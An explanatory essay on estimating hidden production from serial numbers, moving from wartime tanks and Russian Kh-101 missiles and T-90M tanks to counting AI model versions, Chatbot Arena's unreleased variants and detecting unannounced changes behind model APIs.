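If a producer assigns serial numbers at random, there is no key to leak. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tanks and gives each a random number between one and a million. With a reasonable sample, the highest number captured will be close to a million, however many tanks the factory has made. The enemy can estimate the total only from repeat sightings, such as a wreck whose number also appears in a captured repair record.

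The factory must check each new number against a list of those already issued, or about 50 pairs of tanks will share a number. Even if it draws from 100 million numbers, the chance of at least one duplicate without this check is about 40 per cent. If several factories make the same tank, they have to share the list or draw from separate ranges, but separate ranges help the enemy tell the factories apart.

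Random serial numbers cause a larger problem when something breaks. If the 300th through 450th tanks built have a bad weld, a factory with ordinary serial numbers can recall them by giving the first and last numbers. With random numbers, it has to look up all 151 in the table that links serial numbers to production order and send the list to every unit. Mechanics also need access to the table, because they cannot tell from a tank's number which version of a spare part it takes.

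The table can also be lost or captured. The German air ministry's aircraft records are gone, and Air War Publications believes that most were deliberately destroyed. Its researchers are now reconstructing production from loss reports, repair records and other archives. Because the aircraft were numbered in blocks, the researchers can often work out where a block began and ended, which would have been far harder with random numbers. An enemy that captures an intact table can count the entries without using statistics.

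To hide its output, a producer has to disguise the serial numbers on components as well as those on the finished product. According to Ruggles and Brodie, some German guns had as many as six components with their own serial numbers. If tanks have random chassis numbers but their gearboxes are numbered in an unbroken series, the enemy can estimate output from the gearbox numbers.

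## Where has the method been used since, and how well did it work?

Governments rarely publish what they learn from an enemy's serial numbers, so outsiders can check few of the later cases. The Soviet Union made a wartime estimate of German tank production, which Arthur Volz described in a 2008 article. German intelligence studied factory markings on Soviet equipment during the same war, and American analysts did the same in Korea. Sinkov, who worked for the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, wrote in *Soviet Science and Technology* (1954–55) that studies of equipment captured there sometimes showed how many items the Soviets had made and where the plant was. Sinkov does not explain how, though markings are the likeliest source. The samples were small, and some of the equipment may have been several years old, which made it poor evidence of current output.

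In the 1980s Israel let some Americans see the production line for its Merkava tank. The number of tanks was secret, but the visitors could estimate it from the serial numbers. Computer enthusiasts have used the standard formula to estimate that Commodore built 12.5 million Commodore 64 home computers, which agrees with the lowest published estimate. Nobody has a definitive total, so this is a weaker test than Goodman's test with office furniture.

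### The CIA's count of Soviet tanks

The CIA's *The Tank and Assault Gun Industry of the USSR* (1953) put Soviet output for 1951 at 10,950 tanks and assault guns. This is one of the best-documented American estimates of the early Cold War, and it does not appear to have used serial numbers. The analysts started from captured German intelligence files, which described Soviet assembly lines during the war. At the Nizhny Tagil railway-car works, the largest maker of medium tanks, a tank took 97 hours to pass along the line and through final acceptance. Each line held about 28 tanks, so one came off every 97/28 = 3.46 hours, or about seven a day. The works had three such lines, for a total of 21 a day, the same as the German figure for its wartime peak.

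By the end of 1945 the plant had switched two of its three lines to railway cars. The CIA assumed that the third still produced seven tanks a day, and made similar calculations for the other plants. Its total for 1951 equals exactly 30 vehicles a day for 365 days.

The analysts had very little direct information on tank production in 1950 and 1951, and they called this their greatest gap. They knew that Nizhny Tagil was still making railway cars at about the 1949 rate, so they reasoned that the tank line had not switched to railway cars. They also reasoned that a planned economy would not leave the line idle, and that if it was running at all, it was running at full capacity. They conceded that they had no direct evidence either way on the last point.

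They also thought their figure was conservative. The new T-54 tank was larger and more complex than its predecessors, but they expected better machinery, shorter shifts and the return of skilled men from the army to more than make up for that. Still, their figure is an estimate of what the factories could make, so it has the same weakness as the wartime estimates based on German prewar capacity. A line that built seven tanks a day during the war may have built fewer in peacetime.

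Serial numbers from a few new T-54s could have tested the assumption, but the CIA had detailed technical information on only one model, the wartime T-34/85. An American manufacturer had analysed a captured one, and the CIA used the results to work out how much steel, nickel and molybdenum the industry consumed. Markings may have contributed indirectly through the wartime production rates, which the Germans had estimated by three methods, but the CIA removed the description of those methods before releasing the report.

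### Counting Kh-101 missiles

The clearest public example of the method since 1945 comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Western officials said that Russia was running low on missiles and that export controls had crippled its ability to make more. Some analysts thought Russia could build only about three Kh-101s a month. Russian bombers have fired these cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and power plants throughout the war.

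Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia’s Kh-101 Production Capacity*, published in December 2022, tested these beliefs with markings from 16 missiles that had come down in Ukraine. Each Kh-101 carried a 13-digit number. The table splits up two of them, one from a missile fired on 23 November 2022 and one from January 2024, after Russia had started to disguise the numbers:

| Digits | Meaning | November 2022 | January 2024 |
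|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Maker (the Raduga design bureau) | 315 | 315 |
| 4–6 | Version of the missile | 263 | 263 |
| 7 | Quarter of manufacture | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | Last digit of the year | 2 | 8 |
| 9–10 | Batch | 11 | 30 |
| 11–13 | Number within the batch | 001 | 011 |

The November missile was therefore the first in batch 11 of version 263, and Russia had made it in the last quarter of 2022.

The starting point for the count was a missile from the second quarter of 2018, in batch 24 of an earlier version, 648. The batches of that version ran to at least 34, and then the numbering apparently started again with version 263. One missile was the 20th in its batch, so Long War Journal assumed that every batch held at least 20. The minimum is then:

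- one missile from batch 24 of version 648
- batches 25 to 34 of version 648, or 200 missiles
- batches 1 to 10 of version 263, or another 200
- one missile from batch 11 of version 263.

That makes 402. If Russia built the first on 1 April 2018 and the last on the day it was fired, production took 1,698 days, an average of about seven a month.

Most of the choices in this calculation lower the estimated rate. The period is the longest that the date codes allow, and the count leaves out the rest of batch 24 and anything after the first missile of batch 11. Version 648 may have had batches after the 34th that nobody had seen, and a batch may have held more than 20 missiles. The standard formula would also add the average gap between observed numbers to the highest number. Omitting this matters less here, because the highest-numbered missile was less than eight weeks old when Russia fired it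 and was probably near the end of the series.

But 402 is a minimum only if the assumption about batches is right, and the only evidence for that is one missile numbered 20. If some batches were smaller, the true total could be lower. Raduga may also have cut batch 34 short when it changed versions, as German tank makers did with their blocks of 100.

Long War Journal also found signs that production was speeding up. Russia made at least 52 missiles between the tenth of batch 8, built in the third quarter of 2022, and the first of batch 11. Counting from 1 July, that is about 11 a month. But both rates are minimums, so the difference between them does not prove that output rose. The engine maker's announcement in March that it would hire 500 more people was some other evidence of an increase.

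The engines have their own serial numbers, which could in principle provide a component series. But only two photographs showed them legibly, and the same company supplies engines for other missiles.

### Comparing the estimate with other figures

Two Ukrainian officials gave their own figures at the time, both of which Long War Journal quotes. The defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that Russia had made 120 Kh-101s between 23 February and 18 November 2022. In December the deputy head of military intelligence, Vadym Skibitsky, said 240 since the war began. Procurement documents came to light later. Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages* describes an investigation by a private intelligence firm, Dallas, which used invoices and orders for microchips and altimeters. In missiles per month, the figures are:

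| Basis | Period | Kh-101s a month |
|---|---|---|
| Some analysts' view | Up to late 2022 | about 3 |
| Dallas investigation | Before the increase | about 5 |
| Serial numbers | April 2018–November 2022 | at least 7 |
| Serial numbers | July–November 2022 | at least 11 |
| Reznikov | February–November 2022 | 14 |
| Skibitsky | February–December 2022 | 25 |
| Dallas investigation | After the increase | about 50 |

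Long War Journal took the Ukrainian claims as support for its minimum, and Reznikov's figure of 120 fits. Skibitsky's 240 is harder to reconcile with the serial numbers. If each batch held 20 missiles, Russia had made only 201 of version 263 by the first missile of batch 11, and it had probably built some of those before the war. For Skibitsky to be right, either the batches were larger or Russia built a great many missiles over the next few weeks.

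The Dallas investigation, by contrast, suggests that the serial-number estimate may be too high. It put earlier production at 56 missiles a year, whereas the serial numbers imply an average of at least 86 a year between 2018 and 2022. Militarnyi does not say which year the 56 refers to, and it may have been a slow one. If it was not, some of the batches probably held fewer than 20 missiles.

For later years, the documents show plans for at least 633 missiles through 2025 and at least 223 more in 2026. If the 633 are one year's output, that is 53 a month, close to the investigation's rate of about 50. But altimeter orders are a good guide to missile output only if Russia has enough of everything else. The London analysts made this kind of assumption about the V-1 and were wrong because sheet metal was in short supply.

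Nobody outside Russia can check the estimate of 402 the way Ruggles and Brodie checked theirs, because the factory's records are still secret. The main conclusions look right, though. Russia was still making Kh-101s despite the export controls, very probably at a rate of more than three a month.

### From factory to target

The date codes also showed how quickly Russia was using its missiles. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes the remains of two Kh-101s from the attack of 23 November. Russia had made one between July and September and the other in October or November, so the second was less than two months old. A year later the group, which documents weapons in war zones, examined seven more from attacks between November 2022 and September 2023. Russia had fired three within two months of making them and another three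 within three months. These times are upper limits, because the investigators counted from the earliest date the code allowed.

Such a short lag between production and use makes output easier to estimate. The London analysts had to allow for new tanks that had not yet reached the front, but new Kh-101s were turning up in Ukraine within weeks of being made.

The lag is less reliable as evidence about stocks. Conflict Armament Research took it as a sign that Russia was short of missiles. If Russia always fired its oldest missiles first, a two-month-old missile would mean that it had at most two months' production in store. But Long War Journal found that Russia sometimes used newer missiles before older ones. Most analysts also believe that Russia keeps a reserve for a possible war with NATO, and missiles held in reserve never appear in the sample.

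By 2026 the lag varied widely between weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons reveal country may be running on zero reserve* (2026) gives the findings of Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry:

| Weapon | Age or production date when fired, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Shahed-type attack drones | 5 to 15 days old |
| Kh-101 cruise missiles | A few months old |
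| Zircon hypersonic missiles | Made in 2026 |
| S-400 missiles fired at ground targets | Made in 2026 |
| Kh-59 cruise missiles | Made in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Iskander ballistic missiles | Made in 2025 |

Beskrestnov concluded that Russia had little in reserve except Iskanders, of which it had at least 180 to 250. Ukrainian military intelligence has put the Iskander stock at nearly 600.

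A rough calculation suggests that 250 is too low. An Iskander that Russia made in 2025 and fired in June 2026 was at least five months old. Ukrainian intelligence estimates production at 60 to 70 a month, so five months' output would be 300 to 350 missiles. This assumes that Russia fires its oldest Iskanders first. Any permanent reserve would add to the total.

The lag also affects estimates of how many Iskanders Russia makes. According to Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*, procurement documents show that Russia ordered 598 for 2024 and 643 for 2025. In mid-2024 Ukrainian intelligence put production at 720 to 840 a year, 20 to 40 per cent more than Russia ordered for 2024. Russia fired far fewer than it ordered, probably no more than 200 to 250 in 2024 and 350 to 400 in 2025. Wreckage from before 2023 showed that Russia usually fires missiles soon after making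 them, so Missile Matters infers that Russia also built fewer than it ordered.

The dates that Beskrestnov reported weaken this inference, since they show Russia holding Iskanders for months. If Russia had built all 1,241 missiles it ordered for the two years, it would have had about 590 to 690 left. That is close to the Ukrainian figure of nearly 600 in stock, though the match may be a coincidence.

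### Russia starts to hide the numbers

Russia began to hide the markings on its missiles early in 2023. It first ground off the numbers and later used new ones that looked random, according to Kyiv Post (2024), which cites the Ukrainian magazine Defense Express.

The Kh-101 from 2 January 2024 has a 9 where the quarter should be. Defense Express subtracted five and got the fourth quarter. The same subtraction turns the next digit, 8, into 3, for 2023, which suggests that the reading is correct. The disguise is very weak, because anyone who sees only the digits 6 to 9 in a place that used to contain only 1 to 4 can guess the rule.

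If Russia did not alter the batch numbers, this missile also gives a new estimate of output. It was the 11th in batch 30, and the missile of November 2022 was the first in batch 11. If each batch had 20 missiles, Russia built about 390 Kh-101s between the two. That took 10 to 15 months, depending on when in their quarters it made the two missiles, so output was 26 to 38 a month. This would be well above the minimum for late 2022 and below the 50 a month in the Dallas investigation, as expected if production was growing. The calculation suggests that the disguise concealed very little, though it rests on only two missiles and an assumed batch size.

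It is not clear what Russia was trying to hide. Kyiv Post says the aim was to conceal where the components came from, which would protect the suppliers who help Russia evade sanctions. Gary Somerville of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, suggests in RUSI's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles* that Russia may want to mask how fast it is making missiles compared with how fast it is using them. He adds that Russia has not removed markings consistently across its weapons, which may be why Beskrestnov could still read production dates in 2026. Kh-101s made after the invasion also have technical improvements, so an analyst can tell them from older ones without any number.

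Publicity may have prompted the change. Conflict Armament Research and Long War Journal published explanations of the date code in December 2022, and the grinding began soon afterwards. The London analysts' reports were secret, so the Germans had less reason to change their markings. Conflict Armament Research does withhold the final digits of each number, which identify the individual missile, but this also means other researchers cannot use its data to find out how many missiles a batch contains.

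### How many T-90M tanks?

Analysts have had much more trouble estimating production of the T-90M, Russia's most modern tank in regular production. It comes from the same works in Nizhny Tagil that the CIA studied in 1953, now called Uralvagonzavod. Euromaidan Press' *How many T-90M tanks is Russia building* puts the range of estimates at 10 to 300, though the two ends refer to different periods. Conflict Intelligence Team's *How Many T-90M Tanks does Russia Produce?* (2025), by a group that tracks the Russian military through open sources, reviews several of the others:

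| Estimate by | Period | T-90Ms |
|---|---|---|
| Sergio Miller, former British intelligence officer | Part of 2025 | 10 or fewer |
| Michael Gjerstad, International Institute for Strategic Studies | 2024 | about 90, including 28–30 newly built |
| Sergio Miller | 2024 | about 100 at most |
| Jakub Janovsky, Czech analyst | One year | 150–200 |
| Conflict Intelligence Team | 2024 | 250–300 |
| Western intelligence, via *The Wall Street Journal* | One year, as of 2025 | about 300 |

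For 2024 alone, the highest estimate is about three times the lowest. Part of the dispute is over how many of the tanks are new. Gjerstad and Miller think most are older T-90s that the factory has upgraded, in which case production should fall when the old tanks run out. Conflict Intelligence Team thinks the factory now builds them all from scratch. It points out that older T-90As were still fighting in 2025, and that the factory was repairing at least one instead of using its hull for a T-90M.

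None of these estimates uses a series of serial numbers. Gjerstad counted 13 deliveries that the factory had announced by May 2024 and assumed 11 to 15 tanks in each, for a total of 143 to 195 delivered since the invasion. This resembles the Kh-101 calculation, but the number of batches comes from press announcements rather than from the weapons. Conflict Intelligence Team objects that the factory does not announce every delivery, and that videos show trains carrying 20 or even 30 tanks.

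Its own estimate uses a method closer to the CIA's. The factory made up to 140 tanks a year in peacetime, has since moved to three shifts, and has ordered hull-welding equipment that must be able to run around the clock. The team concludes from this that the factory could exceed its old peak. The team also cites unnamed sources who put 2024 production at about 280 tanks.

In 2023, some viewers of a video from the Uralvagonzavod factory saw "379" chalked on a T-90M and concluded that the factory was making 400 or even more than 1,000 tanks a year. Militarnyi's *How many T-90M tanks did Russia produce?* (2023) ridiculed the idea. The number was on the compartment for the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, and workers chalk numbers on all sorts of parts. According to Militarnyi, only a number on the front of the turret or the upper front plate of the hull identifies the tank within its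 batch.

Militarnyi was right to reject the conclusion but dismissed numbers on parts too quickly, since the London analysts got their best tank estimates from gearbox numbers. If each tank has one such compartment and the factory numbers them in order, "379" could be useful. But nobody outside the factory knew whether the series had started that year or several years earlier, or whether it included spares and other models.

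The number that Militarnyi preferred has the same problem. In September 2023 workers were building what it described as the 192nd T-90M. If that counts every T-90M since production began, it is hard to reconcile with Conflict Intelligence Team's figures, which imply roughly 235 to 290 by then. If the count began with a later contract, the two could agree. A single number is almost no help in estimating the total when the start of the series is unknown. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet that dismissed Russian talk of a 300 per cent rise in production as "juggling numbers", may also have been inclined to choose the lower reading.

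### Estimating production from losses

Krpec, Chovančík and Ilavská (2026), in *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) and the fog of war*, lacked serial numbers, so they tried to estimate Russian tank production from the tanks that Russia had lost. Volunteers identify destroyed and captured vehicles by model from photographs and videos. If Russia has 2,000 tanks and 200 are a new model, about 10 per cent of its losses should be that model. If the share is only 5 per cent, the factory has probably made far fewer than people think.

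The researchers estimated how many tanks of each model were available by taking the pre-war stock, adding estimated production and tanks from storage, and subtracting losses. They compared each model's share of the available tanks with its share of the losses up to mid-2024. If the experts' production estimates were right, recent versions of the T-72B3 would have made up about 22 or 23 per cent of Russia's tanks throughout, but their share of losses fell from 17 per cent to less than 10. For the BMP-3M, an infantry fighting vehicle, the expected share rose from 2.7 per cent in 2022 to 11.4 per cent in 2024, while its share of losses fell from 2.2 to 0.6 per cent.

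The researchers therefore cut the production estimates until the shares matched. Their totals for all tank types were about 150 in 2022, 250 in 2023 and 187 in the first half of 2024. They left T-90M production close to the experts' figures, but concluded that nearly all T-90Ms were conversions of older tanks.

This approach assumes that every model runs about the same risk of destruction and that new tanks go to the front almost immediately. A serial-number estimate largely avoids both assumptions. When the London analysts estimated small tyre firms' output from shares of the sample, they could check the shares against serial numbers from the larger firms. The researchers had no such check for tanks.

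Krpec and colleagues defend the assumption of equal risk by arguing that Russia sends its better equipment into the hardest fighting, which cancels out any advantage from better armour. Conflict Intelligence Team believes that commanders are more careful with T-90Ms and often use them to fire from concealed positions. It estimates that T-90Ms make up about 15 per cent of Russia's tanks at the front but only 6 to 7 per cent of tank losses.

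That comparison cannot settle the question, because the 15 per cent comes from the team's own production estimate. If T-90Ms are as likely to be lost as other tanks, their share of losses implies that Russia has about 165 to 230 in service, not the 410 to 500 the team estimates. The loss figures are consistent with either low production or cautious use.

The assumption that new tanks are deployed immediately has also become harder to defend since the period the study covers. Russia lost about 200 tanks in the first five months of 2025, less than half the previous year's rate, as it turned to infantry attacks on foot and motorcycles. Euromaidan Press notes that new tanks can now go into reserve, where they will not appear among the losses, however many the factory builds.

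Serial numbers could probably narrow the range a lot. Russia has lost more than 100 T-90Ms, some of them captured, so Ukraine may well have hull numbers from dozens. If the factory numbers its tanks in order, 20 of those numbers would give the total to within about 5 per cent, not counting any tanks that have yet to reach the front.

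## What markings do AI models and AI software carry?

A serial number distinguishes one tank from another of the same model. AI models rarely need serial numbers because a company trains a model once and then runs many identical copies, so nobody has to identify a particular copy for a recall or repair. Developers do need to tell versions apart, because a new version may behave differently and break software that customers built on the old one. They label each version with a build identifier, which can be a version number, date or code. This is closer to "the Panther's second model" than to a chassis number, so at best it lets an outsider count versions.

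These are the main identifiers that outsiders can see:

| Identifier | Who assigns it | In order? | Dated? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated model name | Developer | By date only | Yes | Nothing, but each date is a separate version |
| Undated model name | Developer | Roughly | No | Nothing |
| Version number of a coding tool | Developer | Mostly | In the registry | Releases within one series |
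| Issue or change number | Code-hosting site | Yes | On the site | Bug reports and proposed changes together |
| AI authorship label | Coding tool | No | Date of the change | Labelled changes, as a minimum |
| Request ID | Provider | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing, unless it runs in order |
| Backend code | Provider | No | No | Nothing |
| Content hash | Computed from the files | No | No | Nothing |
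| Label of a test model | Leaderboard or developer | Rarely | Rarely | Entries seen, as a minimum |

### Model names

Software usually reaches an AI model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request that names a model, and the provider's servers reply. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer API access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All nine use dated or otherwise versioned model names.

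OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, which has a date in its name, is a snapshot, a version that is supposed to stay fixed. Anthropic also used to put dates in its model names, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, but dropped them with its 4.6 generation. Newer names it lists, such as claude-fable-5-2, have no date.

Dates show the order of versions but, unlike the serial numbers on the tyres, they don't show how many there are. If a company's public models are dated 1 March and 1 June, it may have built none or fifty in between.

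Companies choose the numbers in model names largely for marketing, so the numbers are not a reliable count of models. Meta followed Llama 3.3 with Llama 4, and anyone who read the names as a series would wrongly infer a 3.4 and a 3.5. Unlike the gaps in German chassis numbers, these gaps follow no pattern that an analyst could correct for.

Model names also do not correspond one-to-one with models. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anyone counting names would have counted one model, although DeepSeek's release notes listed the changes. Conversely, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and lacks some of those safeguards.

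The same model name can also refer to different versions at different companies. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format. Groq, a competitor, offers the same model without disclosing the format.

Abraham and Bucknall are mainly concerned that outsiders cannot check what a model's name refers to. OpenAI published safety tests of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but did not specify which dated snapshot each name referred to. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its safety report. An API customer has only the name the provider sends back, whereas the London analysts could check a doubtful nameplate against the inspector's stamp or the style of the plate.

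### Numbers that run in order

The version number of a downloadable tool is the closest thing to a serial number in AI software. Anthropic and OpenAI have distributed their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, through npm, a public registry of software packages. The developer chooses each version number, and the registry lists it with the time of publication. The numbers usually have three parts, as in 2.1.40, and the last part normally rises by one with each small release.

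An analyst can count the published versions directly from the registry, but gaps in the numbering may be more informative. Suppose the list runs from 2.1.0 to 2.1.40 but contains only 33 of those 41 numbers. The developer may have built eight versions that it didn't publish, but it may also have skipped some numbers or withdrawn a faulty release. The last number resets to zero when either of the first two changes, so an analyst has to count each series separately, as the London analysts did with bands of chassis numbers. Releases can also differ greatly in size, from months of work to a single spelling correction.

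Code repositories, where programmers store software and record changes to it, also use numbering. GitHub, the largest host, numbers each project's bug reports and proposed changes in a single series. A project that has reached number 5,000 therefore has fewer than 5,000 proposed changes, and most of the numbers may belong to bug reports. If the project is public, anyone can look up what each number refers to.

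Such a number would be more useful if it came from a private project. If a company's release notes mentioned change 48,200 in a private repository, outsiders would learn roughly how many reports and changes its staff had filed there. If the notes a month later mentioned change 51,200, outsiders would also learn that the staff filed about 3,000 a month. The analysts used the same subtraction on two gearbox numbers to estimate tank output.

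Some coding tools also label the changes they make. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author when it records a change. Searching public repositories for that line gives a minimum number of changes made with the tool, since users can turn the line off and companies keep most of their code private. The line also doesn't show how much of a change the AI wrote.

Request numbers would reveal the most if a provider assigned them in order. A customer could send one request at noon today and another at noon tomorrow, then subtract the first number from the second to learn how many requests all customers had sent in a day. Anthropic attaches an ID to each request and, according to its *Release Notes*, has also included the ID in the body of error messages since August 2025. But such IDs are meant for finding a particular request again, and random codes work just as well for that.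 The IDs can't be used to count requests without evidence that they run in order.

### Codes with no order

OpenAI's API can return a code called system_fingerprint with each reply. OpenAI says the code identifies the current combination of model weights (the numbers that training produces), infrastructure and other settings on its servers. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, advises customers to use the code to monitor changes in the system that runs the model.

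The codes look random. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one user's attempt to log them. Four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo returned fp_b28b39ffa8 three times and fp_c2295e73ad once, and four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 returned the same codes in the same proportions.

One model name can therefore have several codes, and two names can share a code, perhaps only because both referred to the same model at the time. When four requests returned two codes, OpenAI was probably running the model on servers with different settings, since it is unlikely to have retrained the model between requests. The code also changes when the customer alters the settings of the request, so someone who varied those settings could collect many codes without OpenAI changing anything.

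A content hash is more reliable, because software computes it from the files and any change to them produces a different hash. Replicate, another company that hosts models, labels each version this way. A researcher who records the hash can later check that the version has not changed. But hashes do not follow the order in which versions are made, so they are as useless for estimating a total as random serial numbers on tanks.

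### Meta's hidden variants

The best public case of outsiders counting unreleased AI models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site then shows the models' names. Companies can also enter unreleased models under made-up names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these unreleased models and identify their owners.

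Their program took part in about 150 of these contests a day from January to March 2025, for a total of 5,864. It first asked both models "Who are you?" It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the program did not distort the rankings.

Most of the models simply answered. One labeled "kronus" identified itself 73 times as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers found 27 unreleased Meta variants on the main leaderboard before Llama 4 was released, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. They also found ten unreleased models from Google and seven from Amazon.

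These labels are mostly arbitrary words, so unlike serial numbers, they can't be used to estimate a total from the highest one seen. But the program kept encountering the same variants, and the repeats indicate whether it missed many. Ecologists commonly estimate how many species in a forest they have not seen by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. Two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves once and two did so twice, so the estimate is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 unseen variant. Meta probably had about 28 variants on the main leaderboard, though this is a low estimate if the site rarely showed some of them.

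Seven of the variants had numbers, from unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, and these names appeared in 18 self-identifications. If a unicorn-engine-8 had existed and been as likely to appear as each of the others, the chance of missing it would have been (7/8)¹⁸, or about 9 per cent, so the series probably stopped at seven. The London analysts could be surer that a plant had only nine moulds for Panther wheels, because they had 48 tyres.

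The names offer other clues. The researchers could not identify the owners of 14 models, including anonymous-engine-1. Since anonymous-engine-2's responses identified it as Llama, Meta probably owned both. Three others of the 14, dasher, dancer and prancer, share their names with Santa Claus's reindeer, so they probably came from one company. OpenAI's gpt4o-lmsys-0315a-ev3-text seems to contain a date, 15 March. The number in Google's zizou-10 could mislead, because Zizou is the nickname of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who wore number 10 for France. There is no reason to think that nine other zizous existed.

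A model's answer about who made it is also weaker evidence than a factory's nameplate. Most replies from Amazon's "raspberry" withheld its identity, and only three named Amazon. Five entries identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models but belonged to a research project run by the leaderboard's organisers.

Singh and colleagues explain that a developer usually finishes with several candidates that differ in their last stages of training or in their settings, so the count of 27 does not mean that Meta trained 27 models from scratch. Two labels can even stand for the same model. Cohere, the AI company where most of the researchers worked, entered two identical copies of one of its own models to see whether they would get different scores.

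The organisers' reply allows a rough check on the counts. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they wrote that they had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI and xAI. That implies three to five for each of those companies:

| Company | Found by the researchers | Organisers' figures |
|---|---|---|
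| Cohere | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | about 3–5 |
| xAI | 1 | about 3–5 |

The organisers' figures cover at least four more weeks, which may explain some of the difference. The rest is an undercount by the researchers, which is expected because they could count only what they observed.

Cohere competes with Meta and had complained about its treatment on the site, so the researchers were not neutral. But in its reply, LMArena disputes many of their claims and not the count of 27 variants. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the figure. The method should still work, since Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows companies to test several variants and gives each its own label. But a company that wants to hide its variants can train them not to answer the question.

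### Watching for unannounced changes

Researchers can also detect a new version when the name stays the same. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. Almost any change to the model shifts these probabilities slightly, even when the prompt is a meaningless question.

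Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, and asked for one token back. The returned token probabilities vary a little even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. The researchers therefore compared each day's average with the next and flagged only very large jumps. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Monitoring one endpoint this way for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

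All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the developer has published a fixed set of weights that anyone can download. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model. The researchers designed it to need only the text of the replies, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return token probabilities. They looked for inputs after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, so that the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the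 tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record. On 29 January, Together AI had started redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Customers who did not read the company's list of changes would have kept requesting the old model by name and getting answers from the new one.

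*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a provider is serving the genuine model. The test compares the API's replies with those of an authentic copy that the tester runs, so it works only for models whose weights the tester has.

None of these methods solves the German tank problem, because the versions they detect carry no serial numbers from which to estimate how many went unseen. An outsider who detects three changes at an endpoint cannot even tell how many versions it has used, because a provider can switch back to an earlier one. The endpoint may have used four versions or alternated between two. If it changes twice between checks, the outsider sees at most one change. The methods also cannot detect versions that the company built but never put behind that endpoint.

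The ecologists' rule doesn't help much with models behind an API either, because one version usually replaces another for good, leaving few repeat sightings from which to estimate how many versions went unseen. Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, were all available at about the same time and kept reappearing.

A detected change may not be a new model, because different chips or software can also shift the probabilities. The data sometimes suggest the cause. At one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts numbers into text.

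Providers can also make monitoring harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models that customers reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. OpenAI may have had reasons other than preventing these checks, and it did not impose the rule on its own API. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, whereas the Allies could record serial numbers from captured German gearboxes without Germany's permission.

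### From internal use to release

The delay between a company's staff starting to use an AI model and outsiders getting access to it is like the time a new tank takes to reach the front. Companies rarely publish the date when internal use began, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives it. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It released the model to a small group of partners 42 days later, on 7 April, the same day it published the card.

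By 6 April, Anthropic's staff had been using a model much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 for six weeks, but an outsider who studied every public model name that day would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was the company's best.

The average number of models in this pipeline is the rate of production multiplied by the lag, as it was for artillery shells. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally every 60 days and releases each one 42 days later. On average it has 42/60 = 0.7 unreleased models in use, so its staff have an unreleased model 70 per cent of the time. If it starts using a new model every 30 days, with the same lag, the average is 1.4.

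The figure of 42 days may be too long or too short, depending on the purpose. Staff received an early version in February and Anthropic kept training the model after that, so the final version spent less time inside the company. The figure may be too short because the model already existed in some form before 24 February, and the release on 7 April was limited. Anthropic held the model back from the public largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Ordinary customers, like the analysts who missed the V-2 test rockets, still had no access to it, so for them the lag had not ended.

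## Can AI chips be counted from their markings?

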